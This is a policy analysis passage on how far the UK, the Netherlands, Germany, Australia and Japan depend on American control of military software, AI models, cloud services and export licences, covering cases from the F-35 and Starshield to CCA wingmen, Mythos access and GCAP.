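Britain had also wanted its own reprogramming laboratory and renewed that request in 2006, according to Bill Sweetman, an aviation writer quoted by TWZ. Washington finally refused in 2009. Sweetman says it did so because it judged that the partners were committed and would trust the United States to act in good faith. The laboratory that opened in 2020 was in Florida.

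The threat worked as well as it did because the Americans wanted Britain's signature. By 2009 Britain had signed and was building two aircraft carriers to fly the jet from. An ally that wants the right to retrain an AI model, or to keep a copy of it, should probably ask before it signs.

Israel is the only country to have negotiated the right to fly its F-35s outside the ALIS/ODIN network, install its own software on them and do the heaviest maintenance itself. It has a special test aircraft for this work, but still needs spare parts from abroad. Israeli F-35s fly with Israeli software, so the limits on other partners come from American policy and from what each country managed to negotiate, rather than from the aircraft itself.

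### The kill-switch claim of March 2025

In early March 2025 the Trump administration abruptly stopped military aid to Ukraine and stopped sharing intelligence with it. Both resumed after about a week. Newspapers in Belgium, Switzerland, Germany and Britain asked what Washington could do to an ally's F-35s if it was willing to cut off a country at war, and they revived an old claim that the jets contain a "kill switch".

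Officials denied that the F-35 could be disabled remotely. General Frederik Vansina, the head of the Belgian armed forces, said he had no indication that this was possible and that the F-35 "is not a remote-controlled aircraft". The Swiss defence ministry said outsiders could not block the jets electronically, and that Switzerland could use them in its own defence without anyone's consent. After two allies said publicly that they were reconsidering their fighter plans, the Pentagon office that runs the programme said "there is no kill switch" (Breaking Defense, 2025).

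The denials are credible. TWZ, which is very critical of the dependence, found no evidence of a kill switch. Building one would also be reckless, since a hostile hacker who found it might be able to use it on American jets. But Washington can stop an ally's fleet from working without such a switch.

A European air force that lost all American support could keep flying its F-35s at first, because its pilots don't need anyone's permission to start the engines. But when a sealed electronic unit failed, the air force would have nowhere to send it. Mechanics could take a working unit from another jet, but that would ground the other jet. Repairing damage to the stealth coating would require special equipment. Meanwhile, the enemy would move its radars and change their signals, and nobody in Florida would be updating the jets' mission data files. Over time, the air force would have fewer working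 jets, and each would be easier to shoot down.

Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how long this would take. Spare parts are short even in normal times, and the shortage often grounds American F-35s, so a small fleet's own stocks probably wouldn't last long.

In 2019 the United States, with the support of other members, removed Turkey from the F-35 programme because it had bought Russian S-400 air defence missiles. Turkey could not take delivery of jets it had already paid for, and its companies lost their places in the supply chain.

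Cutting off a country like Britain would harm the United States far more, because it would break agreements with a close partner and alarm every other customer. The United States also depends on Britain, according to Greg Bagwell, a former Royal Air Force officer, who notes that BAE Systems earned 42 per cent of its revenue in the US in 2023 and only 26 per cent in Britain.

Justin Bronk, an air power specialist at RUSI, accepts that the dependence is real but thinks critics of the F-35 focus on the wrong part of it, because a country that relies on American satellites, targeting and missiles has bigger worries than its data files. He estimates that a credible British force without the F-35 would take a decade and vast investment to build. Britain is developing another fighter with Japan and Italy, but it is years away. If Bronk is right, Britain can hardly repeat the threat it made in 2006.

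### A speed limit over Ukraine

Ukraine came much closer to experiencing a real switch in autumn 2026. Its forces use Starshield, the military version of Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's SpaceX. According to Reuters' *Zelenskiy says Starshield speed limited again, hampering Ukraine's defences* (2026), President Volodymyr Zelensky said on 12 November that for several days the service had worked only at speeds up to 161 kilometres (100 miles) per hour, along the entire front line and over Russian-occupied territory.

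That is fast enough for a truck but too slow for an interceptor drone chasing a jet-powered Russian one. Zelensky said some Russian drones had already hit their targets because the interceptors could not reach them in time. Three days later he warned that the restrictions threatened the defence of Ukraine's energy system before winter, according to PBS News' *Zelenskyy says Starshield restrictions threaten Ukraine's energy defenses ahead of winter* (2026). *Ukraine Says 100% of Missions Are Failing Under Starshield Restrictions*, published by the Ukrainian government-backed outlet UNITED24 Media, reported a claim that every mission was failing after three days of disruption. SpaceX disputed the claim.

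It is still unclear who imposed the limit, or whether it was deliberate. Ukrainian forces had faced similar restrictions in October, which Western newspapers traced to Musk. Meduza's *Zelensky says Starshield again being restricted at the front* (2026) summarises the explanations. Musk accused Ukraine of using Starlink for offensive drone strikes, which the Ukrainian military called technically impossible because the service doesn't operate over Russia. He also said he feared that Russia would shoot down his satellites. Trump said he had not ordered the restrictions and did not know who had. The Pentagon declined to investigate.

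In November SpaceX told Axios that it had made no change. Two Democratic senators, Jeanne Shaheen and Chris Coons, asked the company to preserve its records and say by 30 November who had authorised any limits (EconoTimes, *U.S. Senators Urge SpaceX to Preserve Records on Ukraine Starshield Limits*, 2026). On 2 December *Who capped Ukraine's Starshield?* (Vivdych, 2026) reported that Kyiv said SpaceX had cited a technical issue, that Musk said he had restricted only Starlink, and that NATO could not tell who was responsible.

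Anyone who runs a network can remotely limit service by place or speed, and the customer may not be able to tell whether a limit is deliberate or a fault. This is true even though Ukraine is not a treaty ally and Musk is an unusual supplier. An F-35 with last month's data file will still take off. An AI model that an ally uses over an American company's servers is more like Starshield, because the company can limit it remotely, while a copy on the ally's own computers is more like the data file, because it still works without updates.

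### Replaceable pilots for uncrewed aircraft

The US Air Force also complains about software that only one company can change, and is trying to avoid the problem in its next aircraft. Its Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) programme is developing uncrewed jets, often called wingmen, that fly alongside fighters. A wingman can carry extra sensors and missiles, or go first into an area too dangerous for a pilot. The Air Force wants 500 autonomous aircraft in service by 2032 (Stassis, 2026, *Northrop Grumman's YFQ-48A CCA completes first fully autonomous flight*). In early October 2026 an F-22 pilot controlled a wingman in flight for the first time (D'Urso, 2026, *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*). It was the YFQ-44A, made by Anduril, the American company whose software also connected Britain's Project Asgard. General Atomics makes its main rival, the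 YFQ-42A.

Each wingman has two kinds of software. Flight software keeps the aircraft stable and stops it from crashing, and engineers have to prove it safe before take-off. Mission autonomy software makes decisions a pilot would otherwise make, such as where to search, how to keep formation and when to turn away from a threat. The Air Force has written a government-owned standard for connecting the two, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA). Any mission autonomy software that follows the standard should be able to fly any aircraft that follows it.

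An open architecture standard lets the Air Force buy the aircraft from one company and the autonomy software that flies it from another, which it calls "Mission Autonomy Sold Separately". It published the standard in July 2026 (Smith, 2026, *Air Force Publishes Open Architecture Standards for Mission Systems, Autonomy*). Five companies are competing to supply the software, but only two are publicly known, according to a magazine report summarised in *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)* on Open Arsenal, the Air Force's public portal. The two are Collins Aerospace, part of the defence group RTX, which makes Sidekick, and Shield AI, which makes Hivemind. Each program has flown on both the Anduril and the General Atomics aircraft.

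On one flight, Anduril's aircraft started under Shield AI's software, Hivemind, and switched in the air to Anduril's own, Lattice. Northrop Grumman has done something similar on its own test aircraft with Hivemind and its in-house program, Prism.

These flights are good evidence that the connection works. They are weaker evidence for Open Arsenal's claim that a user can move software between aircraft in hours instead of months, because the companies had already prepared both programs for those aircraft, which a newcomer would still have to do. The companies involved are also all American, so nobody has yet shown that a foreign supplier will be able to use the standard.

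### Can the Netherlands bring its own software?

On 16 October 2025 the Netherlands, which flies the F-35, signed a letter of intent to join the CCA programme. Gijs Tuinman, the Dutch state secretary for defence, said this gave his country "total access" to the programme "on all levels" and let Dutch officials add requirements for Europe, according to Breaking Defense's *Netherlands joins US for drone wingmen development* (2025). He thought the need might soon exceed a thousand wingmen, and called the Netherlands a "jumping pad" for American companies into Europe.

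His own ministry was more cautious. The Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Defence joins US initiative on unmanned air systems* (2025) called the letter a first step and said that Dutch companies and research institutes could take part "in the longer term". It said the country had joined because American technology firms lead the world and working with the US Air Force would strengthen Dutch industry. These are sensible reasons, and nobody forced the Dutch to join.

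In April 2026 the two governments went further and agreed that the Netherlands would acquire prototype wingmen and that its personnel would learn to use them with American crews at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada. They will also develop autonomy together on an open architecture that isn't tied to one aircraft, according to the U.S. Air Force's *USAF, Netherlands formalize partnership on Collaborative Combat Aircraft development*. The announcement neither gives the Netherlands the right to install its own software nor prohibits it from doing so.

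Suppose a company in Eindhoven writes a program that is unusually good at finding mobile missile launchers in forests. It can build the program around the published standard without asking the US government, because American export law generally doesn't control information that its owner has made public. It can test the program in a simulator or on a European drone whose maker has adopted the standard.

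The next step, flying the program on one of the Dutch prototypes, is harder because the company needs access to an American military aircraft and probably to ITAR-controlled documents on its sensors. The Netherlands is outside the AUKUS exemption, so obtaining the documents would usually require a licence or some other exemption. If the company's engineers use them to train the program, a sale to Norway could also need American approval, like the Adelaide firm's sale to Japan.

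The wingman also has to receive commands from a fighter. If a Dutch F-35 pilot wants to send it ahead to search a forest, the command must pass through the F-35's software, which the Dutch can't rewrite. Lockheed would have to add the command in an update, with the American programme office's approval. The Dutch could write a program that meets every requirement of the published standard and still wait years before their pilots could command the wingman from the cockpit.

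Even so, an ally in this position would have more choice than it has with the F-35. A Dutch air force that disliked Sidekick could ask for Hivemind, and perhaps one day for a European program, without replacing the aircraft. Competition should hold down the price, and a dispute with one software company would no longer ground the fleet. The British Ministry of Defence lacked this kind of option to switch when its first Palantir agreement ran out.

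### An open standard with an American owner

The US Air Force can also revise the standard. If a later version adds a new type of sensor message, European companies will have to rewrite their programs to handle it. If some additions were classified, for example to support a secret weapon, an American supplier could build for the full version while a Dutch one worked from the public part. The Dutch program would still be allowed, but it would do less on the same aircraft. This is a possibility rather than a plan, and the Air Force has a strong interest in keeping the standard open because it wants more suppliers.

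Membership gives the Netherlands some influence over those revisions, which an outsider wouldn't have. Allies could also keep using the published version on their own aircraft, whatever Washington did next, because nobody can take back a public document. Their aircraft might then become less compatible with American ones, which is the problem standards are meant to prevent.

American officials seem to expect a mixture of aircraft. Aviation Week's *USAF Sees Secure Cooperation With International CCA Programs* reported that General David Allvin, then the Air Force's chief of staff, said there was a way to share each country's technology while protecting it. *How The USAF Is Preparing For European Allies* (Newdick, 2026) reported in September that American air commanders in Europe were working on interoperability across many future allied systems. An Air Force official has suggested that the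 programme's second round might produce different designs for the US and a foreign partner.

Germany may try putting a European AI pilot in an American aircraft. Airbus (2026) is fitting two Valkyrie drones from the American company Kratos with its own mission system, which includes an AI program called MindShare, and planned to fly them in 2026. Airbus advertises the system as sovereign. Germany would then control the part that makes the decisions, but American re-export rules would still cover the airframe.

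Other bidders offer different mixes of European and foreign design and production. Helsing is designing its own wingman, the CA-1 Europa, while Rheinmetall favours Boeing's MQ-28, which was developed in Australia, according to Aviation Week. Rheinmetall has also partnered with Anduril on a European-built version of Anduril's jet, and General Atomics has offered to assemble and maintain its own jet in Europe, FlightGlobal reported. A factory in Germany would help with the supply of spare parts, a shortage of which would gradually weaken an F-35 fleet, but it would not by itself give Germany the right to change the software.

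Germany hopes to field uncrewed wingmen around 2029, at first mainly for experiments. In November, Aviation Week's *Europe's CCA Industry Moves Faster Than Its Clients* (2026) found that European companies were moving ahead while government funding lagged. If the money arrives late, the American aircraft will have had several more years of testing by the time Germany chooses.

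## Australia's dependence on American cloud, drones and models

Australia already has an uncrewed wingman, while Germany is still choosing one. Boeing's Australian subsidiary developed the aircraft, the MQ-28A Ghost Bat, with the Royal Australian Air Force, and Rheinmetall favours the same model. Australia has also ordered undersea drones from Anduril's local subsidiary, hired Amazon to build a top-secret cloud, and obtained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos model. All the suppliers are American-owned, but Australia controls some of these systems much more than others.

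### The Ghost Bat

Pat Conroy, the defence industry minister, put total government spending on the Ghost Bat at A$1 billion in 2025, according to EX2's *Boeing, RAAF prove Ghost Bat operational effectiveness*. On 8 December that year, a Ghost Bat fired an American AIM-120 missile at a target drone. The next day the government announced about A$1.4 billion more, as Kadidal reported in *Australia announces new funding for MQ-28A after live-fire test*. The Department of Defence's *Defence secretary opening statement* to the Senate confirms that figure.

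On the same day, Boeing (2025) announced a A$754 million contract for seven more aircraft, which should give Australia an operational capability by 2028. That contract is presumably part of the A$1.4 billion, so the total is probably about A$2.4 billion.

Australian engineers wrote some of the Ghost Bat's most important software. BAE Systems Australia, a subsidiary of the British company, agreed to supply the vehicle management system for ten years, according to Australian Aviation's *BAE Systems partners with Boeing on Ghost Bat* (2025). This system lets the aircraft fly safely without a pilot. If the aircraft handles badly in tropical storms, the people who can fix it work in Australia, whereas an air force with a similar complaint about the F-35 has to wait for Lockheed. Boeing presumably owns much of the remaining software, since it is trying to sell the aircraft to the US armed forces.

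EX2 reported that the Ghost Bat's status under the ITAR "remains unclear", so Australia may need American permission to export it. Greene reports in *RAAF AI combat drone* that a partnership with Rheinmetall has brought a first foreign customer closer. If the aircraft contains controlled American parts, or Boeing's American engineers supplied controlled data, a large German order would probably need State Department approval. Otherwise, Boeing would need only Australian approval for the aircraft.

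The AIM-120 missile is a separate problem because it is American and the US government decides who gets it. Conroy said in February 2026 that Australia was considering British-made weapons for the Ghost Bat (Kadidal, *Australia explores European weapons integration for Ghost Bat*). A second missile would help both Australia and foreign buyers if the US refused or delayed a sale.

The Australian air force wants the Ghost Bat to fly with its American crewed jets, the F-35, Super Hornet and Growler. In the 2025 trials the Ghost Bat teamed with an E-7A Wedgetail, a radar and command aircraft. An Australian F-35 pilot who wanted to direct a Ghost Bat from the cockpit would probably depend on an update from Lockheed, as a Dutch pilot would.

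### The Ghost Shark

The Ghost Shark is a large uncrewed submarine for long-range surveillance and strikes. In September 2025 the Australian government signed a five-year, A$1.7 billion contract with Anduril Australia to deliver, maintain and keep developing it, according to the Department of Defence's *Equipping the Royal Australian Navy with next generation autonomous undersea vehicles* (2025). The Jerusalem Post reported that Conroy promised dozens of vehicles, with the first in service from January 2026.

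Official sources disagree about who paid for Ghost Shark's earlier development. The ministers' release counts about A$140 million as government investment since 2022. But *Ghost Shark Mission Zero*, from the defence department's innovation agency, ASCA, describes A$140 million contributed jointly by the government and Anduril, plus a A$20.1 million co-investment in 2024 to prepare for production. Janes also describes the original project as co-funded, so joint funding is more likely. Sole funding would give the government a stronger claim to own the result.

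Ministers call the Ghost Shark "Australian-designed", but Janes reports that Anduril based it on its own vehicle, the Dive-XL. Both descriptions may be partly right. *Fleet of Ghost Sharks set to patrol our waters* (DSTG, 2025) reports that Australian defence scientists and the navy worked on the project with Anduril. When ministers announced the contract, they did not say who owns the design or software, or whether American export rules apply.

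If the navy finds that the vehicle mistakes whales for submarines, it can ask Anduril to retrain the recognition software under the development part of the contract. If the two disagreed on price, the navy might want to hire another Australian company instead, but whether it could do so would depend on who owns the code and whether that company may see it.

Ministers see strong export prospects for the Ghost Shark. If Anduril's Australian engineers worked from American technical data, selling one to Japan would require American approval, while a sale to Britain might qualify for the AUKUS exemption. Anduril shares Australia's interest in easier exports because it wants to sell vehicles from its Sydney factory. In June 2026 the company argued that Washington should loosen export controls so that allies can help produce weapons, according to The Strategist's *As Trump restricts frontier AI,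 Australia needs options* (2026).

### A top-secret cloud from Amazon

In July 2024 the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), which intercepts foreign communications and defends government networks, announced a partnership with Amazon Web Services to build a top secret cloud, worth at least A$2 billion over ten years. The cloud will hold the most sensitive material of Australia's ten intelligence agencies and let them share it with the defence forces, according to the Office of National Intelligence's *Australian Government Announces Top Secret Cloud* (2024). Tech Monitor reported that Amazon will build three data centres at secret locations and that ASD will use AI to analyse intercepts and reports.

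An analyst with an intercepted call from a ship could then find another agency's satellite picture of the same ship in one search, without requesting it and waiting. An AI model could look for such matches continuously, but only if it can read both records.

No American law or contract forced Australia to choose Amazon, but its other known option, Microsoft, was also American. Microsoft negotiated with the Office of National Intelligence for about 18 months before withdrawing in 2022, according to Capital Brief's *The long and winding road to Amazon’s $2 billion Top Secret*. Amazon could offer a proven design because it had similar contracts with the United States and Britain. Andrew Shearer, then the head of Australian intelligence, expected the deal to increase interoperability with the country's most important intelligence partners.

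The Prime Minister of Australia's *Amazon data centre investment in Australia* calls the cloud "sovereign". The data centres will be in Australia, and the Australian Signals Directorate presumably controls who may enter them and read the data. But the cloud runs on Amazon's software and relies on the company for updates and new AI services. An American order to Amazon could stop those even if the installed system kept running.

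Such an order is unlikely, because American agencies would lose some of the intelligence Australia shares with them. It is still conceivable, since American sanctions reportedly disrupted the International Criminal Court's access to technology platforms in 2025, according to The Strategist's *To maintain access to frontier AI, decide where independence matters most* (2026).

Australia is more likely to be locked in to American suppliers than cut off by them. ASD has also signed a three-year, A$70 million contract with AWS, worth more than ten times its previous 13 AWS contracts combined, according to iTnews' *ASD signs $70 million AWS cloud contract*. By the mid-2030s, ten agencies will have built their searches and AI tools around Amazon's services. Australia could make it easier to change suppliers by requiring its agencies to keep data in open formats and periodically test whether another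 cloud can run their most important tools.

### Ten days with Mythos

Anthropic initially limited Mythos Preview, its model for finding software flaws, to the American and British governments and about 50 mostly American organisations. On 3 June 2026 it extended access to 15 more countries. Information Age's *Anthropic gives Mythos AI to Australia’s cyber defenders* reports that the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) welcomed the inclusion of the Australian government and Australian companies. The Strategist's article on Australia's options credits ASD and other Australian bodies with negotiating this access.

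The Commerce Department's order reached Anthropic ten days later, Australian time. It named Mythos 5, a newer model than the preview Australia had received. American companies including Dragos and Cisco kept access to the preview, but the EU's cybersecurity agency lost it, according to Constantin (2026) in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*.

Australia seems to have been among the allies that lost access to Anthropic's Mythos model. The Economist's *Australia locked out of Anthropic’s most advanced AI models* reported that allies' permissions "evaporated overnight", with no exemption for Five Eyes members. In early July Information Age's *Australia regains Anthropic’s Fable AI but not Mythos* reported that Australian agencies had not regained the model. ASD neither confirmed nor denied the loss, and a spokesperson told the magazine that the agency was working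 with American and other partners on the "implications of frontier AI models". A former British intelligence official told The Economist that spy agencies would probably get Mythos back and that negotiations had begun, so ASD may have regained it privately.

The loss mattered little to most of the government. In May the Department of Home Affairs had told agencies that they "do not need access to the most advanced frontier AI models" to stay protected, according to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*. The advice was convenient, since Australia had no access to Mythos at the time, but it was also sensible, because agencies with unpatched servers should patch them before worrying about undiscovered flaws.

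The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) protects systems that the best-equipped attackers want to enter. According to a US senator quoted in The Economist, the head of the National Security Agency said that Mythos had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. Even if that account is exaggerated, ASD would want to run the same test on its own classified systems, including the new cloud.

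In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised company boards to consider the risks of foreign ownership, control or influence over their AI vendors. Its guidance did not mention the June order, as iTnews' *Foreign control of AI vendors a board-level risk, ASD says* points out, but the timing suggests the two may be connected.

### Would data centres give Australia leverage?

Four days after the order, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a Canberra think tank, published three proposals on its site, The Strategist. They appear in the article that describes ASD's negotiations over Mythos. The first is that Australia host the data centres where American companies train their models, so that "the Americans need us as much as we need them". Australia has land, renewable energy and a stable government, and is far from Iranian missiles. The companies are keen to build there.

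If Anthropic trained its next model in Victoria and Washington then barred foreigners from using it, Australia could threaten to withdraw the data centre's permits. Anthropic would risk losing months of work, so it would lobby hard for an Australian exemption. But the Commerce Department would decide, and it could license the Australian technicians who keep the centre running while still barring ASD from the model. It made a similar distinction when it eased the Mythos order on 26 June.

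The threat would also be expensive to carry out. Australia would lose the jobs and tax revenue, and other investors would notice.

Amazon had already invested A$9.1 billion in Australia when the government announced the company's further data-centre plans, yet Australia still got no exemption in June. This is only partial evidence that such investment does not win exemptions, because Amazon's centres mostly sell ordinary cloud services. A site that an American laboratory needed to finish its next model would matter more to the US government.

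Capital Brief's *Australia has stronger AI bargaining chips than we realise* is optimistic about Australia's bargaining power, and the Lowy Institute's *Power dilution and the AI chokepoint* adds minerals and energy to the things the AI industry needs from Australia. The Strategist article that cited the court sanctions, published a day before the three proposals, took the opposite view. It argued that such strengths are valuable but "do not compel reciprocity" from the countries that control frontier models and advanced chips. The pessimistic view is more convincing in a crisis, because the United States can find another site for a data centre more easily than Australia can replace Mythos.

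Australia's bargaining power is greatest before it grants permits for the data centres. Britain got its assurances on the F-35 while the Americans still wanted it to sign, and Australia could make approval conditional on computing time for its researchers or an installed copy of each model for its agencies. A laboratory could promise both, subject to American law. Without such terms, the data centres would mainly deepen Australia's ties to American suppliers.

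Canberra may also have to make concessions before it gains anything. Australian copyright law exposes companies to lawsuits if they train models in Australia on other people's work, so the Strategist article calls for a compromise. Writers and publishers would bear much of the burden of that compromise, even if Washington gave Australia nothing in return.

### The alliance and the middle powers

The second proposal is to persuade Washington that Australia helps the United States stay ahead in AI, through the alliance, Five Eyes, and training centres that relieve the strained American power grid. The June order is strong evidence against relying on such an appeal in an emergency, since Britain made a similar one and got nothing.

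Persuasion has worked better on slow decisions, such as the AUKUS exemption, which Congress wrote into law after years of lobbying. Since the exemption doesn't obviously cover commercial AI models, The Strategist's *Australia just learned an old lesson from the AI age* suggests explicit terms for AI services in allied export arrangements. This would give Australian diplomats something definite to ask for.

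The third proposal is closer cooperation on AI with Europe, Japan, South Korea and Canada. Together these countries have more money and engineers than Australia, but they too depend on American-designed chips. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, asks in The Economist whether an administration that had just refused them access to Fable would sell them enough chips to train a copy of it.

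A group of middle powers could build models for translation, logistics or sonar analysis, which don't need to be the best in the world. The Economist finds a reason to try in the history of Britain's nuclear programme. Congress cut off nuclear cooperation with Britain in 1946, although British scientists had shared their early research, and full cooperation resumed only after Britain had shown it could build its own bomb. This suggests that Washington shares more with allies that can manage without its help. The comparison is imperfect, because Britain needed to build a working bomb only once, while a competitive AI model goes out of date within months.

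### The case for shared systems

Australia has about 28 million people and a very large area of ocean to watch. The Australian Signals Directorate's *ASD Corporate Plan 2026-27* states that ASD "cannot operate effectively alone". ASD relies on its Five Eyes partners to understand global threats and collect intelligence, and it shares its own work in return. A purely Australian cloud would cost more and might make that exchange harder. If it left Australian analysts with a poorer picture of a Chinese fleet, owning the software would do little to make up for the loss.

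On this view, the cloud and the Ghost Shark are both sensible purchases. Australia got a working undersea drone in about three years by starting from an Anduril design, with a local factory and more than 40 Australian suppliers. The argument applies less well to Mythos, which Australia had also agreed to share, because the American government ended that arrangement without consulting Australia.

Australia's national AI plan, published in December 2025, is mainly about the civilian economy, while the defence budget funds military AI. ASD's plan includes investment in "next-generation data science and AI". The 2026 defence investment programme also prioritises REDSPICE, ASD's main expansion programme, which the new cloud supports. The corporate plan lists technology capability as a new risk, but doesn't explain how ASD would replace an American model that Washington withdrew.

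The Strategist article sceptical of Australia's leverage recommends that the government first decide which capabilities it must control itself, then spend its limited money on those. One such step, which the top-secret cloud has made cheaper, would be for ASD to negotiate for copies of several models to run inside Australian data centres, including at least one open-weight model that no foreign government can recall.

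## Japan's fighters, defence software and place outside the AUKUS exemption

Japanese engineers wrote the flight software for the F-2 fighter because the US government would not hand over the American version. Australian engineers also wrote the flight software for a combat aircraft, the Ghost Bat, but they did so because Boeing chose to develop it in Australia. Japan is now building its next fighter with Britain and Italy and deciding how much American AI to put into its command system, both without the AUKUS exemption.

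### Why Japan wrote its own flight software

In 1985 the research arm of Japan's defence agency announced that Japan could develop an advanced fighter by itself, except for the engine, for about $1 billion. After long discussions with Washington, Japan agreed in November 1988 to base the aircraft, first called the FS-X and later the F-2, on the American F-16 instead. Japan would lead and pay for the development, and American firms would get 40 per cent of the work, according to *U.S.-Japan Cooperative Development* (1995), a report by GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress.

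Many in Congress feared that F-16 technology would help Japan's commercial aircraft industry. President George H. W. Bush ordered a review in early 1989, and Japan accepted tighter terms, including about 40 per cent of any production work for American firms. The US released some design and software data, but it withheld the source code for the digital flight controls, as GAO's *U.S.-Japan FS-X Codevelopment* recorded in 1990.

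The FS-X could not fly safely without that software. Designers make such fighters unstable so that they turn quickly, and a computer has to keep correcting the controls. As a way round its refusal, Washington offered to have the F-16's American maker write the software in the United States with minimal Japanese participation. Japan decided to write its own instead. The American offer would have given Japan a proven product sooner, but Japanese engineers would have learned little and would presumably have needed the Americans for later changes.

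The programme's estimated development cost rose from ¥165 billion in 1987 to ¥280 billion in 1992, and the first flight slipped by about two years, to 1995. The software can't account for all of this, because Japan also gave the aircraft a wing 25 per cent larger than the F-16's, made from composite materials by a new method, and the two sides spent months deadlocked over who would own the results. GAO gives no separate cost for the software, but American officials considered it the only serious technical obstacle left before the first flight. The US Air Force offered to test the software on American test aircraft, and Japanese officials reportedly replied that they didn't need the help.

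In return, Japanese engineers learned to make a fighter's systems work together, which they had done little of before. GAO expected this to make Japan less dependent on American suppliers in future aircraft programmes. The benefit still shows in the F-2. The Japanese defence ministry's 2027 budget request includes ¥12.8 billion (about $80 million) to adapt ten of them to carry a Japanese long-range anti-ship missile. By contrast, an F-35 operator would have to go through Lockheed to add its own missile.

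Under the project's agreements, the US could have for free any technology that Japan had essentially developed from American material, but had to pay for the rest. Both sides accepted that five technologies, including the radar, were Japanese. In December 1993 Japan asked to add twelve more, and Washington agreed to four. Thirty years later, an Adelaide firm that trains its software on American camera data has a similar problem, because using that data limits what it can do with the software.

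### A fighter with three owners

The F-2's successor is the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP), a stealth fighter that Japan, Britain and Italy plan to have in service by 2035. In 2020 Japan's defence ministry picked Lockheed Martin as its candidate to help integrate the new aircraft, but two years later Japan joined Britain and Italy instead. The ministry's requirements included the freedom to modify the aircraft. Britain, which had threatened to leave the F-35 programme over software access, wanted much the same.

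The lead companies from Japan, Britain and Italy each own a third of Edgewing, the joint venture developing the fighter. Großwald's *GCAP Signs First Tri-National Contract* reports that Edgewing received its first contract, worth £686 million, in April 2026 and will remain the "design authority" until after 2070. A design authority decides whether a change to an aircraft is safe and acceptable. In July the company won a further £4.6 billion, according to Joint Forces News' *Edgewing Awarded £4.6bn GCAP Contract*. If Japan wants a new missile on its jets in 2045, it will ask a company that is one-third owned by Japanese industry. That is a much better position than an F-35 customer's, but it is less clear how far Japan could go if Britain and Italy objected.

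GCAP's freedom from American export law is harder to establish, because the partners don't seem to have published a list of American parts. The main suppliers are mostly from the three partner countries. A consortium that includes Leonardo's British arm and Mitsubishi Electric is developing the electronic warfare systems, according to *First 'International Contract' for GCAP* (White, 2026). Britain's Rolls-Royce, Japan's IHI and Italy's Avio Aero, which belongs to the American company GE Aerospace, are developing the engine. American ownership alone doesn't put an Italian engine part under the ITAR, but American technical data or help from GE's engineers in Ohio could.

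Controlled parts are more likely to enter further down the supply chain. Edgewing's chief executive, Marco Zoff, told AIN (2026) that the plan for dividing the work already reaches fourth- and fifth-tier suppliers, although it isn't final. If one of those suppliers put an American military-grade chip in a radar module, Japan, Britain and Italy could probably still sell the jet to Australia under the exemption for American components in equipment sold to friendly governments. A sale to a Gulf state would need the State Department's permission. Edgewing can replace the chip cheaply while the radar is still being designed, but after certification it would have to repeat the tests.

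Japan's own rules have also restricted exports. For years it limited most defence sales to five categories, such as rescue and mine clearance. It abolished that restriction in 2026, and its National Security Council now decides on each weapon sale, with weapons going only to countries that have a defence technology agreement with Tokyo, according to the US government's International Trade Administration. A British company may therefore have a customer that is acceptable to Washington but not to Tokyo.

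Little is public about the AI inside the fighter, but more is known about the uncrewed aircraft that Japan wants to fly beside it. Japan's defence ministry has asked for ¥9.7 billion (about $60 million) to develop a wingman that can deceive and jam an enemy and make some decisions by itself. The ministry and the Pentagon agreed in December 2023 to study AI for such aircraft together. But a Japanese GCAP pilot who wants to send a wingman ahead will rely on cockpit software that Edgewing controls, whereas a Dutch F-35 pilot depends on Lockheed.

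### Licences without the exemption

Japan needs approvals that Authorised Users in Britain and Australia can often skip. An American company needs a licence to ship a controlled part to Japan. It also needs a technical assistance agreement if its engineers will explain to a Japanese company how the part works, and a manufacturing licence agreement if the Japanese company will make the part. The State Department must approve both agreements. Congress also ordered faster licensing for Australia, Britain and Canada, as the law firm Perkins Coie explains, but left out Japan. Japan's government can still buy through Foreign Military Sales.

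If an Osaka company wanted the American camera data that the Adelaide firm used, it would first have to wait for the State Department to approve an agreement setting out the data, the work and everyone involved. The Adelaide firm could receive the data the same week. If the Osaka company later hired a specialist firm in Nagoya, it would probably have to amend the agreement. Both companies would need American permission to sell the finished software to the Philippines, so Japan's disadvantage is mainly that development takes longer.

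Such approvals accumulate over a long project. GAO found that State Department licences for the FS-X had risen from 75 to 518 in about two years. The burden would be even heavier for AI developers if they needed new American sensor data each time they retrained a model. Waiting for approvals gives Japanese companies more reason than Australian ones to collect their own data.

To join the exemption, Japan would have to convince Washington that it can keep secrets. *Under Takaichi, JAUKUS is increasingly plausible* (The Strategist, March 2026) lists the weaknesses. Japan's main secrecy law sets a maximum of ten years in prison for a leak, compared with life in Australia and the US, and doesn't cover some related offences, such as possessing or concealing secret material. The law on trade secrets requires proof that the thief wanted to profit, so it is better suited to prosecuting dishonest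 employees than spies. Japanese universities have weaker defences against foreign interference than Australia's.

Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi won over two-thirds of the lower house in February and has promised an anti-espionage law and a central intelligence agency. Japan had already begun to tighten its rules with a law, in force since May 2025, that created security clearances for people in private companies who handle sensitive economic information. *Japan's Information Security and Defence Reforms* (Ogi and Hughes, 2026) traces how information security has become a central part of the country's defence policy. The Strategist judged in March that Japan was "not yet ready" for AUKUS's second pillar but was getting closer.

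Congress wrote the exemption for Australia and Britain by name, so it would have to add Japan even if Japan improved its laws. The general licence for partner governments that the State Department announced in November might be a quicker route, if it covers Japan.

Japan can still join some AUKUS activities. In July 2025 it took part in an experimental exercise with uncrewed maritime systems under Pillar II, according to the defence ministry's summary of its 2026 budget. Japan's lack of an exemption matters more in joint development, which requires engineers to exchange data for years, than in an exercise, where organisers can license a few items and control what each visitor sees. *Into gear*, a study of defence industry cooperation between Australia, Japan and the US, lists differences in industrial security among the remaining barriers.

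### American command software under a Japanese model

Japan's Self-Defense Forces (SDF) have not used AI in their command system. OECD's *Japan Considers Palantir AI for Military Command and Control* (2026) summarises press reports from June 2026 that the SDF were considering Palantir's Maven and had tried it in exercises. On 5 August the Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported that they were also considering Anduril's Lattice. *Japonya ordusuna ABD yapımı yapay zeka planı* (2026), from the Turkish news site Haberler, says the aims are to make decisions faster and work better with American forces.

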